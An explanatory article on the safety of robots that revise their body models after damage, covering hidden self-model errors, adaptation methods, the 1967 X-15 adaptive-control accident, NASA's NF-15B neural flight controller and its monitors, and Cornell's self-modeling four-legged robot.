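# Safety of robots that relearn their own body after damage

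## Body models, damage and the tested envelope

A robot's self-model describes its own body, including the lengths of its limbs, the positions of its joints, and how it moves when its motors receive a command. Engineers usually specify this model in advance, and it stays fixed for as long as the robot is in use. Some robots, most of them research machines, instead revise the self-model after a part breaks or wears out, or adjust their control to a body that no longer matches the old model. A six-legged robot can keep walking with a leg missing, and a drone can stay in the air after losing a rotor. But the revised model can be wrong, and the tests used to judge the robot safe did not cover its new behavior.

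Adaptation means any change the robot makes to its self-model, its controller or its choice of behavior after its body has changed.

### Kinematic and dynamic self-models

A kinematic self-model describes geometry. Given an arm's joint angles, it returns the hand's position. A dynamic self-model describes motion under motor commands. It returns where the body will be a moment later and how fast it will be moving, so it also depends on masses, friction and motor strength. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between kinematics, which covers the geometric limits on motion, such as an arm that can turn only about its joints, and dynamics, which covers how forces and torques produce acceleration.

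Some self-models are explicit. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) describe each rotating joint by the direction of its axis and a point on that axis. To locate the hand, their program applies the rotation about each axis in order along the arm. Differentiating that calculation gives the Jacobian, a matrix that converts joint speeds into hand speed. Other self-models are implicit, such as a neural network that learns to predict the next pose from recent poses and commands without storing the length of the forearm as a single number.

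Several parts of a robot use the self-model. A planner uses it to simulate candidate motions and picks one to execute. A controller uses it to calculate the joint angles or torques needed to produce a desired hand position or acceleration. A safety monitor computes where each link is and checks its distance to the nearest person or wall, or it compares predicted motion with observed motion and raises an alarm when the difference, called the residual, grows. Some robots also have a safety filter, which alters a command just before it reaches the motors if a model predicts that the command would take the robot out of the safe set, the states it must never leave. Barrier conditions are one way to express this requirement. Other robots have a backup controller, which is simpler and previously validated, and takes over when a monitor flags the main controller as unsafe.

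All of these can share one self-model, and for reasons of cost and convenience they often do.

Self-model error is the difference between what the self-model predicts the body will do and what the body does. The residual is the part of that error that the robot's sensors detect, so it can be zero even when the error is large.

### Sudden damage and gradual wear

A collision that snaps a leg instantly makes the robot's self-model wrong, usually by a lot. With wear, such as a loosening gear or a tire losing pressure, the error grows gradually over weeks. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, lists actuator wear, loose joints, sensor drift, changed payloads and a replaced hand among the changes that occur without any explicit signal to the robot. A repair such as a replaced hand also changes the body, and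 the old self-model may fit the repaired robot no better than it fits the broken one.

The material also affects how damage develops. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) work with soft actuators built from plastic lattices, which lose function gradually as individual struts break. Soft actuators often last only hours or even minutes of continuous use, so a changing body is normal for robots that use them.

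Slow change is hard for a monitor to detect. An alarm threshold set to detect a snapped leg will miss a gear that loosens slightly each day. Continuous recalibration can make this worse, because each small update keeps the residual low while the body drifts from the one engineers tested. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a proposed framework for grading how far to trust robots, therefore recommends watching trends such as repeated replanning, declining grasp quality and frequent safety-filter activation. These can reveal a shrinking margin even when no single event counts as a failure.

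### A bent arm and a weak brake

For example, an arm that moves in a plane might have links of 0.5 m and 0.4 m. A collision bends the second link by 15 degrees at its base, just beyond the elbow. The elbow's encoder, the sensor that measures the joint angle, still works, but it cannot detect the bend because the bend lies past the joint.

When the robot tries to stretch its arm out straight, the self-model puts the tip 0.9 m in front of the shoulder. The real tip is 0.5 + 0.4 cos 15° = 0.886 m in front and 0.4 sin 15° = 0.104 m to the side. The distance between those two points is 2 × 0.4 × sin 7.5°, or about 10.4 cm. It is the same in every pose because the bend always turns the second link about the elbow by 15°.

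Suppose the engineers required the modeled tip to stay at least 5 cm from any obstacle. A motion that just meets this requirement could send the real tip toward a point 5 cm inside the obstacle. A bend of about 7 degrees would be enough to use up the whole margin. A monitor that uses the same joint readings and link lengths would compute a tip position of 0.9 m straight ahead, exactly as planned, and report no fault.

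Chen and Tan measured a milder version of this on an undamaged, simulated seven-joint arm. They compared two self-models that differed only in their joint axes, which one had learned from camera images and the other from measured hand poses. With either model, the program that solves for joint angles brought the *modeled* hand to within about 0.03 mm of its targets. When the arm carried out the commands, it missed by an average of 2.3 mm with the better model and 7.6 mm with the worse one. On a simulated four-legged robot, the worse model had the smaller modeled error, although its actual foot error was nearly ten times larger. Errors of a few millimeters would not hurt anyone, but the comparison shows that how closely a robot reaches its targets in its own model is no evidence that the model fits its body.

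The same thing can happen with the dynamic self-model. A mobile robot that travels at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² has a stopping distance of v²/(2a) = 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m. If worn brakes halve the deceleration to 1 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 0.5 m. If the robot begins to brake 0.3 m from a wall, as its old model allows, it hits the wall at about 0.63 m/s. To stop in the original 0.25 m, it would have to travel no faster than about 0.7 m/s. Even if every position sensor is accurate, the error stays hidden until the robot brakes, because cruising at a steady speed doesn't test the brakes.

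### What a safety claim covers

A claim that a robot is safe always depends on conditions, even if they are unwritten. For the braking robot, the claim would be roughly that with this body and this controller, at up to 1 m/s on a dry level floor, the robot stops within 0.3 m. The tested envelope is the set of bodies, states, commands and surroundings for which there is evidence that the robot is safe. Worn brakes put the robot outside this envelope before any adaptation starts, so the tests no longer apply even though the software hasn't changed.

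A robot operating outside its tested envelope, such as one moving a bent arm slowly in an empty room, may be harmless, but nobody has shown that it is. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks in robots and other agents that plan with learned models, similarly notes that when a robot leaves the region in which its controller was mathematically verified, the original guarantee lapses, but this does not prove that no controller could bring the robot back.

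Adaptation then changes a second condition of the claim, the controller or the model it relies on. The survey warns that an update may improve performance under recent conditions but degrade something that worked before, and that good task scores after the update do not show that a previously safe behavior is still safe. The usual answer is revalidation, which means repeating the safety checks whose assumptions are affected by a change of body, model or controller. Machinery law has a similar requirement, but there may be no time to revalidate a robot in the field.

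Adapting is not necessarily riskier than keeping the old controller, because the old controller and the damaged body are also an untested combination, and quite possibly a worse one. The robot could also stop, which works well for a factory arm but not for an aircraft in flight.

### Three ways to adapt

The most direct approach is to re-estimate an explicit self-model. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra, 2025) does this for a six-legged robot with broken legs. It describes the body as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per leg segment, with zero marking a missing segment. The damaged robot walks with its normal gait while a motion sensor records how the body rolls, pitches and turns. A search program then simulates many candidate bodies and keeps those whose motion best matches the recording. It finds the missing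 segments in under ten minutes and produces a model that an engineer can read and check. Avtges and colleagues' method for a soft robot wrist is much faster because they train a network on many kinds of damage beforehand. After a new cut or burn, the system only has to find the best weighted mix of predictions it already has, which takes seconds of data.

A robot can also skip the diagnosis and search stored behaviors by trial. Before deployment, engineers use a simulator to build a behavior map, a collection of varied behaviors with their predicted performance. The damaged robot tries a promising behavior, measures how well it works, and uses the result to choose the next. It may never identify which part broke. This approach is limited because the simulations model the robot's body before the damage. Avtges and colleagues point out that such methods often depend on the damaged robot still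 behaving somewhat like that simulation. Even an intact robot has a reality gap, the difference between a behavior's results in simulation and on the physical robot, and damage can widen it.

Engineers can also let a trained policy adjust from recent experience. A policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that maps observations to motor commands. If it trains on many simulated bodies and receives a short history of its own commands and motions, it can infer what has changed and compensate without any change to its weights. Nguyen and colleagues describe one example, SplitAdapter, a system for humanoids that lift and carry objects. It estimates the load separately from other mismatches in the robot's dynamics. With a 6 kg load, outside the training range, it completed 93.3 percent of tasks, against 60 percent for a version that did not separate the two. This test changed the payload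 rather than damaging a limb, but the mechanism is the same. This kind of adaptation is the hardest to inspect for safety, because the software on the damaged robot is identical to the software that passed the tests, and the revised body model exists only as temporary activity inside a network.

### From a wrong self-model to untested behavior

The simplest way for damage to cause an accident involves no adaptation. The planner just relies on a wrong prediction. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (Pokhrel, Datar and colleagues, 2026) studies off-road vehicles with punctured tires and broken suspensions. A punctured tire drags, so the vehicle pulls to one side even when commanded to drive straight. A planner that still uses the healthy model may then send it into an obstacle or off a cliff. Small errors add up over distance,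 so an unmodeled drift of 2 degrees per meter puts a vehicle less than 2 cm off its line after 1 m but about 1.7 m off after 10 m.

Optimizers can make model errors more harmful. An optimizer compares many candidate actions and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome, so it favors actions that look good only because the model is wrong. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives a clear example from a benchmark in which a robot arm moves a cube. The learned model wrongly predicted that some grasps that missed the cube would still attach it to the arm, and the planner, which had trained against that model, exploited the mistake. Retraining the model on the planner's own failures raised success on the harder tasks from 66.6 to 84.8 percent with one of the study's two models.

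Better average accuracy does not remove this problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a model ranking behavior A above behavior B when B is actually better. It proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the robot can choose from a large enough set of behaviors. It also gives a limit on how far ahead a robot can plan before the loss from a reversal may exceed a chosen size. The theory covers idealized decision problems with finitely many states, so it does not directly provide a planning limit for a damaged arm, but it does suggest that a robot with a doubtful self-model should plan only a short way ahead.

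Exploratory trials after damage are themselves hazardous. Most methods need data from the damaged body, and the robot has to collect it while its model is still wrong. Pokhrel and colleagues object to this and instead have a health-monitoring system describe the damage in words, then use the description to select a suitable prediction without any trial driving. This cut prediction error by up to 81 percent, mostly in simulation, though a wrong description would presumably lead to a wrong model. Avtges and colleagues add that a partly broken machine is likely to degrade further during a slow adaptation, so the new model may already be out of date when the robot finishes learning it.

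Cautious motion can also leave the error undetected if it is uninformative. Informative motion, which control theorists call excitation, is varied enough to distinguish between competing self-models. If the bent arm described earlier had a sensor that measured only the distance from shoulder to tip, the bend would change that distance by 0.8 cm with the arm straight, which is easy to dismiss as noise. With the elbow at 90 degrees and the bend folding the link further inward, the change would be 8.7 cm. *Force/Torque-Based Kinematic Adaptation for Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Henshaw, 2026) proves a general version of this for arms that learn the geometry of a tool by touch. The prediction error is the error in the Jacobian multiplied by the joint velocity, so it constrains the model only along directions in which the arm moves. For example, the robot cannot learn the length of the tool it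 is holding during a rigid push straight into a hole.

Control theorists have known for decades that a small prediction error does not imply accurate parameters when the motion lacks information in some direction. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) repeats this warning and proposes continuing test movements until the estimator's uncertainty has shrunk, instead of stopping once the prediction error looks small. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes how, without such movements, disturbances can make the estimates drift during quiet operation, after which the system can behave badly in bursts.

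Learning about the body conflicts with protecting it, and engineers resolve this conflict in different ways. Farghdani and colleagues avoid varied test movements to spare the damaged robot, and work from one recording of its ordinary gait. Other researchers choose motions to distinguish between rival models. Farghdani and colleagues also report that noise, timing errors and slippery ground can make a wrong body model fit the recording better than the right one, so they filter the signals first. Even a clear residual can have several causes. *Towards Safe World Models* lists a change in dynamics, an outdated sensor reading, an outside disturbance and a command that the robot never carried out. If a robot attributes the effect of an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind, to its own body, it will learn a wrong body model.

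Finally, the monitor may share the error, as it did with the bent arm. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an outdated body model can undermine every other safety mechanism, because a check in simulation is only as accurate as the simulated body. This applies to safety filters and backup controllers as well as alarms. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of fault tolerance in computer-controlled machines, recommends running different estimation and control methods side by side to reduce the risk that one modeling error affects every subsystem. For the arm, a camera that measures the tip's actual position would be enough, as would a tilt sensor on the second link if the arm moves in a vertical plane.

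An extra sensor helps only if the check measures the right quantity. Chen and Tan compared their two models by how well each reproduced camera images of the arm. The scores were close, and changing the background from white to black reversed the ranking, but the models' errors in predicted hand position differed by a factor of almost 14. Chen and Tan conclude that a self-model meant for control needs an independent physical reference, such as the measured position of the hand.

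The check also has to come in time. With an independent speed sensor, the robot with worn brakes could detect the weak deceleration almost as soon as it starts to brake. But if it is then 0.3 m from the wall and needs 0.5 m to stop, it will still hit the wall. An earlier brake test in open space could prevent the collision.

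## NASA's F-15 with a frozen tail surface

### The X-15 accident of 1967

On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams died when his X-15, a rocket-powered research airplane, broke apart while descending from the edge of space. He was flying the third of three X-15s operated by NASA and the US Air Force, and the only one with an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the first aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with such a system.

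A tail surface turns an airplane by deflecting air, so the same movement of the surface has a strong effect in dense air and almost none in the thin air at the top of an X-15 flight. One solution is a table that changes the controller's settings with measured airspeed and altitude. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 controller adjusted itself without such a table. It converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rotation rate, subtracted the measured rate, and multiplied the difference by an adjustable number, the gain, to set how far the tail surface moved. The controller raised the gain until the surface began to tremble slightly, a sign that the system was on the verge of instability. It lowered the gain if the trembling grew beyond a preset size and raised it again if the trembling faded.

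The gain was in effect a self-model consisting of one number, and a higher value meant that the tail was having less effect at that moment. The system inferred this effect from the trembling, but turbulence and electrical noise resembled trembling and pushed the gain too low. Large pilot commands could saturate the electronics and mask the trembling, so that the gain climbed too high. The system then became unstable, and the trembling grew into a self-sustaining oscillation, called a limit cycle, with the tail moving at its maximum rate of about 26 degrees per second. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so saturation in pitch could leave no control in roll. On two flights the airplane briefly became uncontrollable in roll this way. NASA nevertheless considered the MH-96 superior to the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere.

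Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, argue that the X-15's adaptive controller, the MH-96, failed. They simulated the airplane with this controller and represented an electrical disturbance early in the flight as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated airplane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading and went into a spinning dive while the gain oscillated, much as on the real flight. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated airplane recovered under the same conditions. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller.

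NASA's later analysis, *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), instead traces the chain of causes to the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc and disturbed the airplane's electrical system for almost three minutes. Malfunction lights came on for the computer that fed the instruments, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and Adams had no reliable control. His main attitude display had two modes, and his inputs were consistent with reading it in the wrong mode. Ground controllers saw erratic data but kept telling him that he looked good. He reported a spin at 10:34:01 and came out of it 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 entered its limit cycle, and the airplane began to break up 17 seconds later. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and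 Barshi, 2014) likewise describes electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that together shaped the pilot's decisions.

Both accounts include the oscillation, and Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to it. But the simulation assumes the 80 percent loss, leaves out the failing instruments and the confusing display, and doesn't reproduce the recovery from the spin. It is therefore weak evidence that a better adaptive controller would have saved Adams. The limit cycle was not a surprise, and NASA's article *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* lists it among the anomalies that seemed benign within a single subsystem and became deadly in combination.

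Adams could have switched off the MH-96, which Barshi and colleagues think would probably have prevented the final oscillation. The procedure called for switching it off when he took manual control of the small steering rockets, but he forgot under an extremely high workload. NASA made disengagement automatic on the F-15.

### From the pilot's stick to the tail

Adaptive control research shrank after the X-15 crash, according to *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* by Burken, Hanson and colleagues. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project applied adaptive control to the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter with two extra surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wing. Flight tests of the project's second-generation controller, which used neural networks, began in early 2006.

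The main test was a frozen stabilator. An F-15 has two stabilators, horizontal tail surfaces that pivot as a whole. They pitch the nose when they move together and help roll the airplane when they move in opposite directions. If the left one freezes, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and a strong roll the pilot didn't command.

The controller described by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* first feeds the pilot's stick movement into a reference model, a short set of equations for an airplane that handles well. The roll equation is a simple lag like the X-15's, and the pitch equation has a chosen natural frequency and damping. The equations produce the motion that the real airplane should match.

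The next step, dynamic inversion, works out which surface positions would produce that motion. It relies on a simplified onboard aerodynamic model, which is the F-15's dynamic self-model:

acceleration = A·x + B·u

Here x is the airplane's current motion and u is the position of its control surfaces. A describes how the current motion affects the acceleration, and B how much acceleration each degree of surface movement produces. Solving for u gives the command:

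u = B⁻¹(desired acceleration − A·x)

If the model were perfect, the airplane would follow the reference model exactly. A frozen stabilator makes B wrong, and a change in the airplane's stability makes A wrong.

A conventional feedback controller corrects ordinary errors in rotation rate using the current error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. The neural network adds a further correction for errors too large for this controller to handle well.

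The network never changed A or B. NASA's first-generation system had estimated aerodynamic parameters in flight, but the second generation corrected errors without identifying the damage. None of its variables represented a stuck left stabilator. This allowed the system to respond to damage that nobody had anticipated, but it gave pilots and engineers no diagnosis to check and no warning that, say, a full-stick roll might now go out of control.

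### The learning law

Each axis of rotation had its own simple network, which multiplied a handful of inputs by adjustable weights and added up the results. The pitch network's inputs included the commanded pitch acceleration, the pitch-rate error, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), commands from the roll and yaw axes, and a constant. The weight on the pitch command changed how strongly the controller responded. The weight on the roll command let the pitch axis cancel some of the coupling between roll and pitch, and the weight on the constant helped retrim the airplane.

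Eighty times a second, the system updated each weight w by this rule:

dw/dt = −G(Z·b + L·|Z|·w)

- b is the input that the weight multiplies.
- Z is the learning signal, a weighted sum of the rotation-rate error, its integral and its derivative.
- Z·b makes the weight change when the error and the input occur together. If the nose lags every time the pilot commands a pitch, the weight on the pitch command changes to strengthen it. Under the project's sign convention, a more negative weight means a stronger command.
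- G, the adaptation gain, sets how fast the weights change.
- L·|Z|·w is a damping term that pulls the weight back toward zero whenever there is an error. With a steady input and an error that never changes sign, the two terms cancel once the weight reaches the size b/L, so it stops growing there.

When Z reaches zero, learning stops, even if the weights don't suit the damage. A proof guaranteed that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded, but the error can still oscillate within those bounds and make the airplane hard to fly.

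The engineers restrained the network in two ways. Dead zones stopped it from responding to small errors, so that it would not keep adapting when the airplane was undamaged. The engineers flew moderately aggressive maneuvers in a simulator without any failure and set the dead zones at 120 percent of the errors they saw. Limits on the network's weights capped its control authority.

The weight limits restricted how much the network could compensate for damage. If a frozen stabilator halved the pitch response, the network, leaving the feedback controller aside, would have to double the command, which takes a weight of size 1. A limit of 0.5 allows only one and a half times the command, so the airplane would deliver 75 percent of the intended response. In the flights with a frozen stabilator, the weight on the pitch command generally reached its limit of 0.5.

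### Two pilots in formation

For the frozen-stabilator flights, software held the left stabilator at its trim position, the angle needed for steady flight, or at 2 or 4 degrees from it. Two test pilots then flew in formation with another airplane and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings below 4 count as satisfactory. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these ratings for fine tracking, the part of the task in which the pilot holds a precise position:

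| Left stabilator | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Frozen at trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The failure by itself was milder than the engineers had expected. On his first attempt, Pilot A found the pitch response unpredictable and reported a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections enlarge the swings they are meant to stop. He flew the same failure again on a later date and gave it a 3. He had learned to fly the damaged configuration himself, so the network had less to improve.

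With the network on, the pitch response generally improved. Pilot A, flying with the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, said the airplane felt less sluggish and he no longer noticed the coupling. Consistent with his report, the airplane's measured natural frequency in pitch rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, and the unwanted roll from pitch commands fell by about 30 percent near that frequency. The response still fell short of the reference model by enough for a pilot to notice.

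Pilot B, however, experienced a roll oscillation in two of his three flights and rated the roll axis a 7, meaning a pilot could not achieve adequate performance even with the most effort he could tolerate. Two pilots are too few for a reliable average. But the three failures produced practically the same response in this task without adaptation, so the differences between Pilot B's flights probably came from what the network had learned.

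Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the weights recorded at the end of each flight, held them constant in a mathematical model of the airplane, and changed them one at a time to see the effect of each. In the flight they examined, most of the trouble came from the weight that fed roll signals into the pitch axis. Setting it to zero made the roll response look normal but brought back some of the unwanted pitching. Raising the weight on the roll command from 0.15 to its limit of 0.5 worked better, restoring the roll response with no apparent drawback.

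The network never made this change because its dead zones, which were sized on a healthy airplane, filtered out the roll errors. Holding formation is mostly a pitch task, and even during the roll oscillation, the roll errors stayed below the threshold for learning.

Burken and colleagues attribute the large dead zones to one of the network's inputs, the output of the feedback controller, which the system computed from the same error as the learning signal. This input and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so their product kept moving the weight in one direction, even when the errors were tiny. A larger weight had the same effect as a higher feedback gain. With a delay of four or five computing cycles (about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds) between the network and the flight computers, a high gain led to oscillation, which produced more error and further weight growth. The X-15's gain climbed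 in a similar way. The engineers set large dead zones and weight limits to contain the weight growth, but the dead zones also blocked useful learning in roll.

The pilots may also have affected the learning. During the failures they unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to get an essentially pure pitch response. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes note that this correlates pitch with roll and could change how the weights adjust. Suppose a pilot always adds 1 unit of roll command to every 2 units of pitch command. A correction of 1 unit could then come from a weight of 0.5 on the pitch command, a weight of 1 on the roll command, or any mixture of the two, with the same error in each case. These weights produce different corrections only when the pilot moves the stick in another direction, so diagonal inputs are an example of the uninformative motion described in the previous section. A pilot who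 compensates well for the damage can therefore leave the network with weights that suit only that pilot's way of flying.

### When the weights did not settle

NASA also tested a failure that made the airplane less stable in pitch. The canards normally move with the angle of attack to keep the airplane close to neutral stability. Software multiplied this movement by a factor between 1 (normal) and −1.75, and negative factors made the canards move the wrong way. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth reports the effect on the stability margins, which measure how far a control loop is from instability.

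The network clearly helped in this case. At a factor of −1.5, the gain margin without adaptation was 1.7 decibels, so an 18 percent drop in the loop's gain would have made the airplane unstable. With adaptation, the margin was 5.0 decibels, so it would have taken a drop of about 44 percent.

These figures describe the system after one series of maneuvers. The weights kept changing as the pilot maneuvered, especially with the larger failures. For instance, when the pilot repeated a frequency sweep, a test in which he moves the stick back and forth faster and faster, without resetting the network, the weight on the pitch command hit its limit of 0.5. The airplane matched the reference model better, but the loop gain had risen and the margin at high frequencies had shrunk. Bosworth warns that further growth could eventually excite vibrations in the airplane's structure. He expects that gusts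 or a sudden evasive turn might have a similar effect on the network.

The learning law rewarded small tracking errors and had no measure of stability margin. An engineer who looked only at tracking would have seen steady improvement. The dependence on history also makes testing harder. Two flights with the same software and the same failure could end with different controllers, so testing one gives only limited evidence about the other. A tested envelope would cover the adapted airplane only if it included the sequence of maneuvers that had trained it.

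### The redesigned controller and the F/A-18 flights

Burken and colleagues redesigned the network to deal with these problems. They replaced the input from the feedback controller with the reference model's commands, which removed the main cause of runaway growth. Each axis got one dead zone instead of one for every input, and in roll it was only 2 degrees per second. The yaw network learned from errors in sideslip, the airplane's sideways motion through the air. Learning slowed automatically during large, abrupt commands. All weights also decayed a little at every step, so those that did nothing to reduce the error faded.

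The changes helped when the stabilator was frozen. When pilots banked from one side to the other, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, about the same or worse with the old network, and 7 with the new one. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the average fine-tracking rating was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the old network and 3 with the new one.

Weight decay did not fully stop the drift. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the preparations for these flights, and its conference version includes a record of a piloted simulator test with no failure. The network still kept adapting, and four yaw weights grew throughout the test. They stayed far below 1, and switching the network off caused only a slight yaw.

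In 2013 NASA used an F/A-18 fighter to test a more modest adaptive design, developed for the Space Launch System, its large Moon rocket. Control software made the jet's pitch motion match the rocket's, and the jet flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. According to NASA's article on the X-15, the adaptive part supplements a fixed-gain controller. It strengthens the controller's response when the tracking error is excessive and weakens it when unwanted frequencies, such as those of an oscillation, appear. The F-15's learning law did not respond to this sign of danger. NASA chose a simple algorithm with direct ties to classical stability margins. The agency also reanalyzed the X-15 accident during the F/A-18 tests.

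### A monitor that tripped too late

The F-15's network ran on a single research processor with no backup. Larson and colleagues thought the worst likely fault was a hardover, a command that quickly moves a control surface in one direction and holds it there. The main flight computers, which had fourfold redundancy, therefore checked the network and could disconnect it. The pilots required that no disengagement push the airplane more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from steady flight, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity.

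The first monitor compared the airplane's motion with fixed limits on quantities such as angle of attack, rotation rates and acceleration. If any value went outside its limit, the flight computers returned to the conventional control laws. In a test with a nose-up hardover, this monitor tripped at 6 g, but the airplane's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor did not trip.

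The monitor worked as designed, but it measured acceleration, which was an effect of the bad command. By the time the acceleration reached 6 g, the nose was already rotating upward, and the load kept growing until the tail had moved back and stopped the rotation. For example, if the load keeps rising at 15 g per second for 0.3 seconds after the monitor trips, it grows by another 4.5 g. A lower threshold would have tripped the monitor sooner, but one close to the 1 g of level flight would disconnect the network in ordinary turns.

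The engineers' solution, the floating limiter, monitored the network's command instead of the airplane's response. It placed a window with an upper and a lower edge around the current command. Inside the window, the command could change at any rate. The window followed the command slowly, so a command that kept moving in one direction would reach the edge and could then move no faster than the window. When the command reached the edge, the limiter stopped the network's learning and started a timer. If the command was still at the edge when the time ran out, the flight computers disconnected the network. A fixed outer limit could also trigger disconnection.

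The limiter was tight in pitch. Before a failure, its window drifted by only 1 degree per second squared each second, and the window's edges appear to have been 52 degrees per second squared from its center. If a fault suddenly commanded 300 degrees per second squared, the limiter would let through about 52, and the network would be off a tenth of a second later. In the hardover test, the limiter held the excursion to about 2.3 g.

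NASA checked the structural loads in simulation by inserting a hardover at a different half-second point in each run, so a 20-second maneuver took 40 runs. The engineers wanted loads to stay below 80 percent of the design limit. In one run with the left stabilator frozen, the airplane peaked at about 2.5 g with the limiter and 8.5 g without it. Without the limiter, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 150 percent of the design limit.

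With the limiter, pilots could not pull the stick back faster than the window drifted, and in some simulated runs with the largest failures, the limiter disconnected the network almost immediately. It also did little about bad learning. A command that keeps reversing may never stay at one edge long enough to start a disengagement, so an oscillation like Pilot B's could pass through. A slowly growing error could move the window with it until it reached the outer limit.

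### What would remain after real damage

Software commands simulated every failure in these flights, so the left stabilator still worked and the airframe was intact. When a monitor tripped, control returned to conventional laws that engineers had validated on an intact airplane. After real damage, disengaging the network would leave those laws controlling a damaged airplane.

The remaining protection would depend on the damage. With a stabilator frozen near trim, the pilots' ratings without adaptation, mostly 3 and 4, suggest that they could have flown home on the conventional laws. The canard failures look worse. At a factor of −1.5, a trip would have cut the tolerable drop in gain from 44 to 18 percent, perhaps in the middle of a maneuver. At −1.75, which NASA had flown only without adaptation when Bosworth wrote, the tolerable drop was about 7 percent. With a slightly worse failure, the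 conventional laws could not have kept the airplane stable. Bosworth mentions an airplane lost in 1984 after its wings changed their sweep angle without the matching transfer of fuel, which changed its stability more than its control system could handle. A backup controller is useful only if it can recover the damaged body, a condition that matters even more for drones that have lost a rotor.

The floating limiter would still block a sudden hardover because it acts on the command regardless of the airplane's condition. But its settings came from simulations of an airframe at full strength, and a cracked tail might fail well below 80 percent of the original design limit.

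The limiter also relied on information that would not be available in a real accident. Its window needed to be tight before a failure, looser for the first three seconds after it, and different again once the airplane had settled. The drift rates also depended on the type and size of the failure. For the roll axis, the final rate was 500 degrees per second squared each second with the stabilator frozen at trim, but 100 with a canard failure. The test airplane's flight computers could select the right values because they had created the failure themselves. After real damage, something would first have to detect and identify the failure, a step the network was designed to avoid.

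## The Cornell robot that inferred its own shape

A four-legged robot at Cornell University reconstructed its own body from a few motions, then used the reconstruction to work out how to walk. The network on NASA's F-15, by contrast, corrected errors without describing the damage. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) present the Cornell robot as the first physical machine to recover its own structure with little prior knowledge.

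The aim was to limit the number of physical trials. Robots without a self-model could already recover from damage by trial and error, but they needed hundreds or thousands of attempts. Bongard explains in Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured* that a planetary rover can't make that many attempts because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

### From a first motion to a gait

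*Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006), an earlier report on the robot, gives its dimensions. The body is 14 cm square seen from above, and each side has a leg with a 9.5 cm upper part and a 12.5 cm lower part. Motors turn the four hips and four knees. Joint sensors confirm that the motors reach their commanded angles, and two tilt sensors measure how far the body leans sideways and forward. The robot infers its shape from the tilt readings alone.

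The program starts with a list of parts but no information about how they fit together. A candidate body can be any flat arrangement of the eight limbs, including one long chain. The program then works through a cycle:

1. The robot moves its joints to a set of angles, holds the pose and records the tilt. The first set of angles is random.
2. The program evolves 15 candidate bodies in a physics simulator. It makes small random changes to each candidate, replays every motion so far, and keeps the changes that bring the simulated tilts closer to the recorded ones.
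3. It simulates possible next motions on all 15 candidates and picks the one on which their predicted tilts differ most.
4. The robot performs that motion, and the cycle repeats until it has made 16 motions.
5. The program takes the most accurate candidate and searches, in simulation, for a sequence of joint movements that carries it as far forward as possible. The robot then executes this gait.

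*Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams* (Bongard, 2009) describes in more detail how the program chooses a motion in later experiments on the same robot. Each motion turns one or two joints downward by 30 degrees and the others upward by 30 degrees, which gives 8 + 28 = 36 possibilities. The program scores a motion by the variance of the 15 predicted sideways tilts and of the 15 predicted forward tilts. If every candidate predicts the same tilts, the variance is zero and the motion would not help the robot tell which candidate is right.

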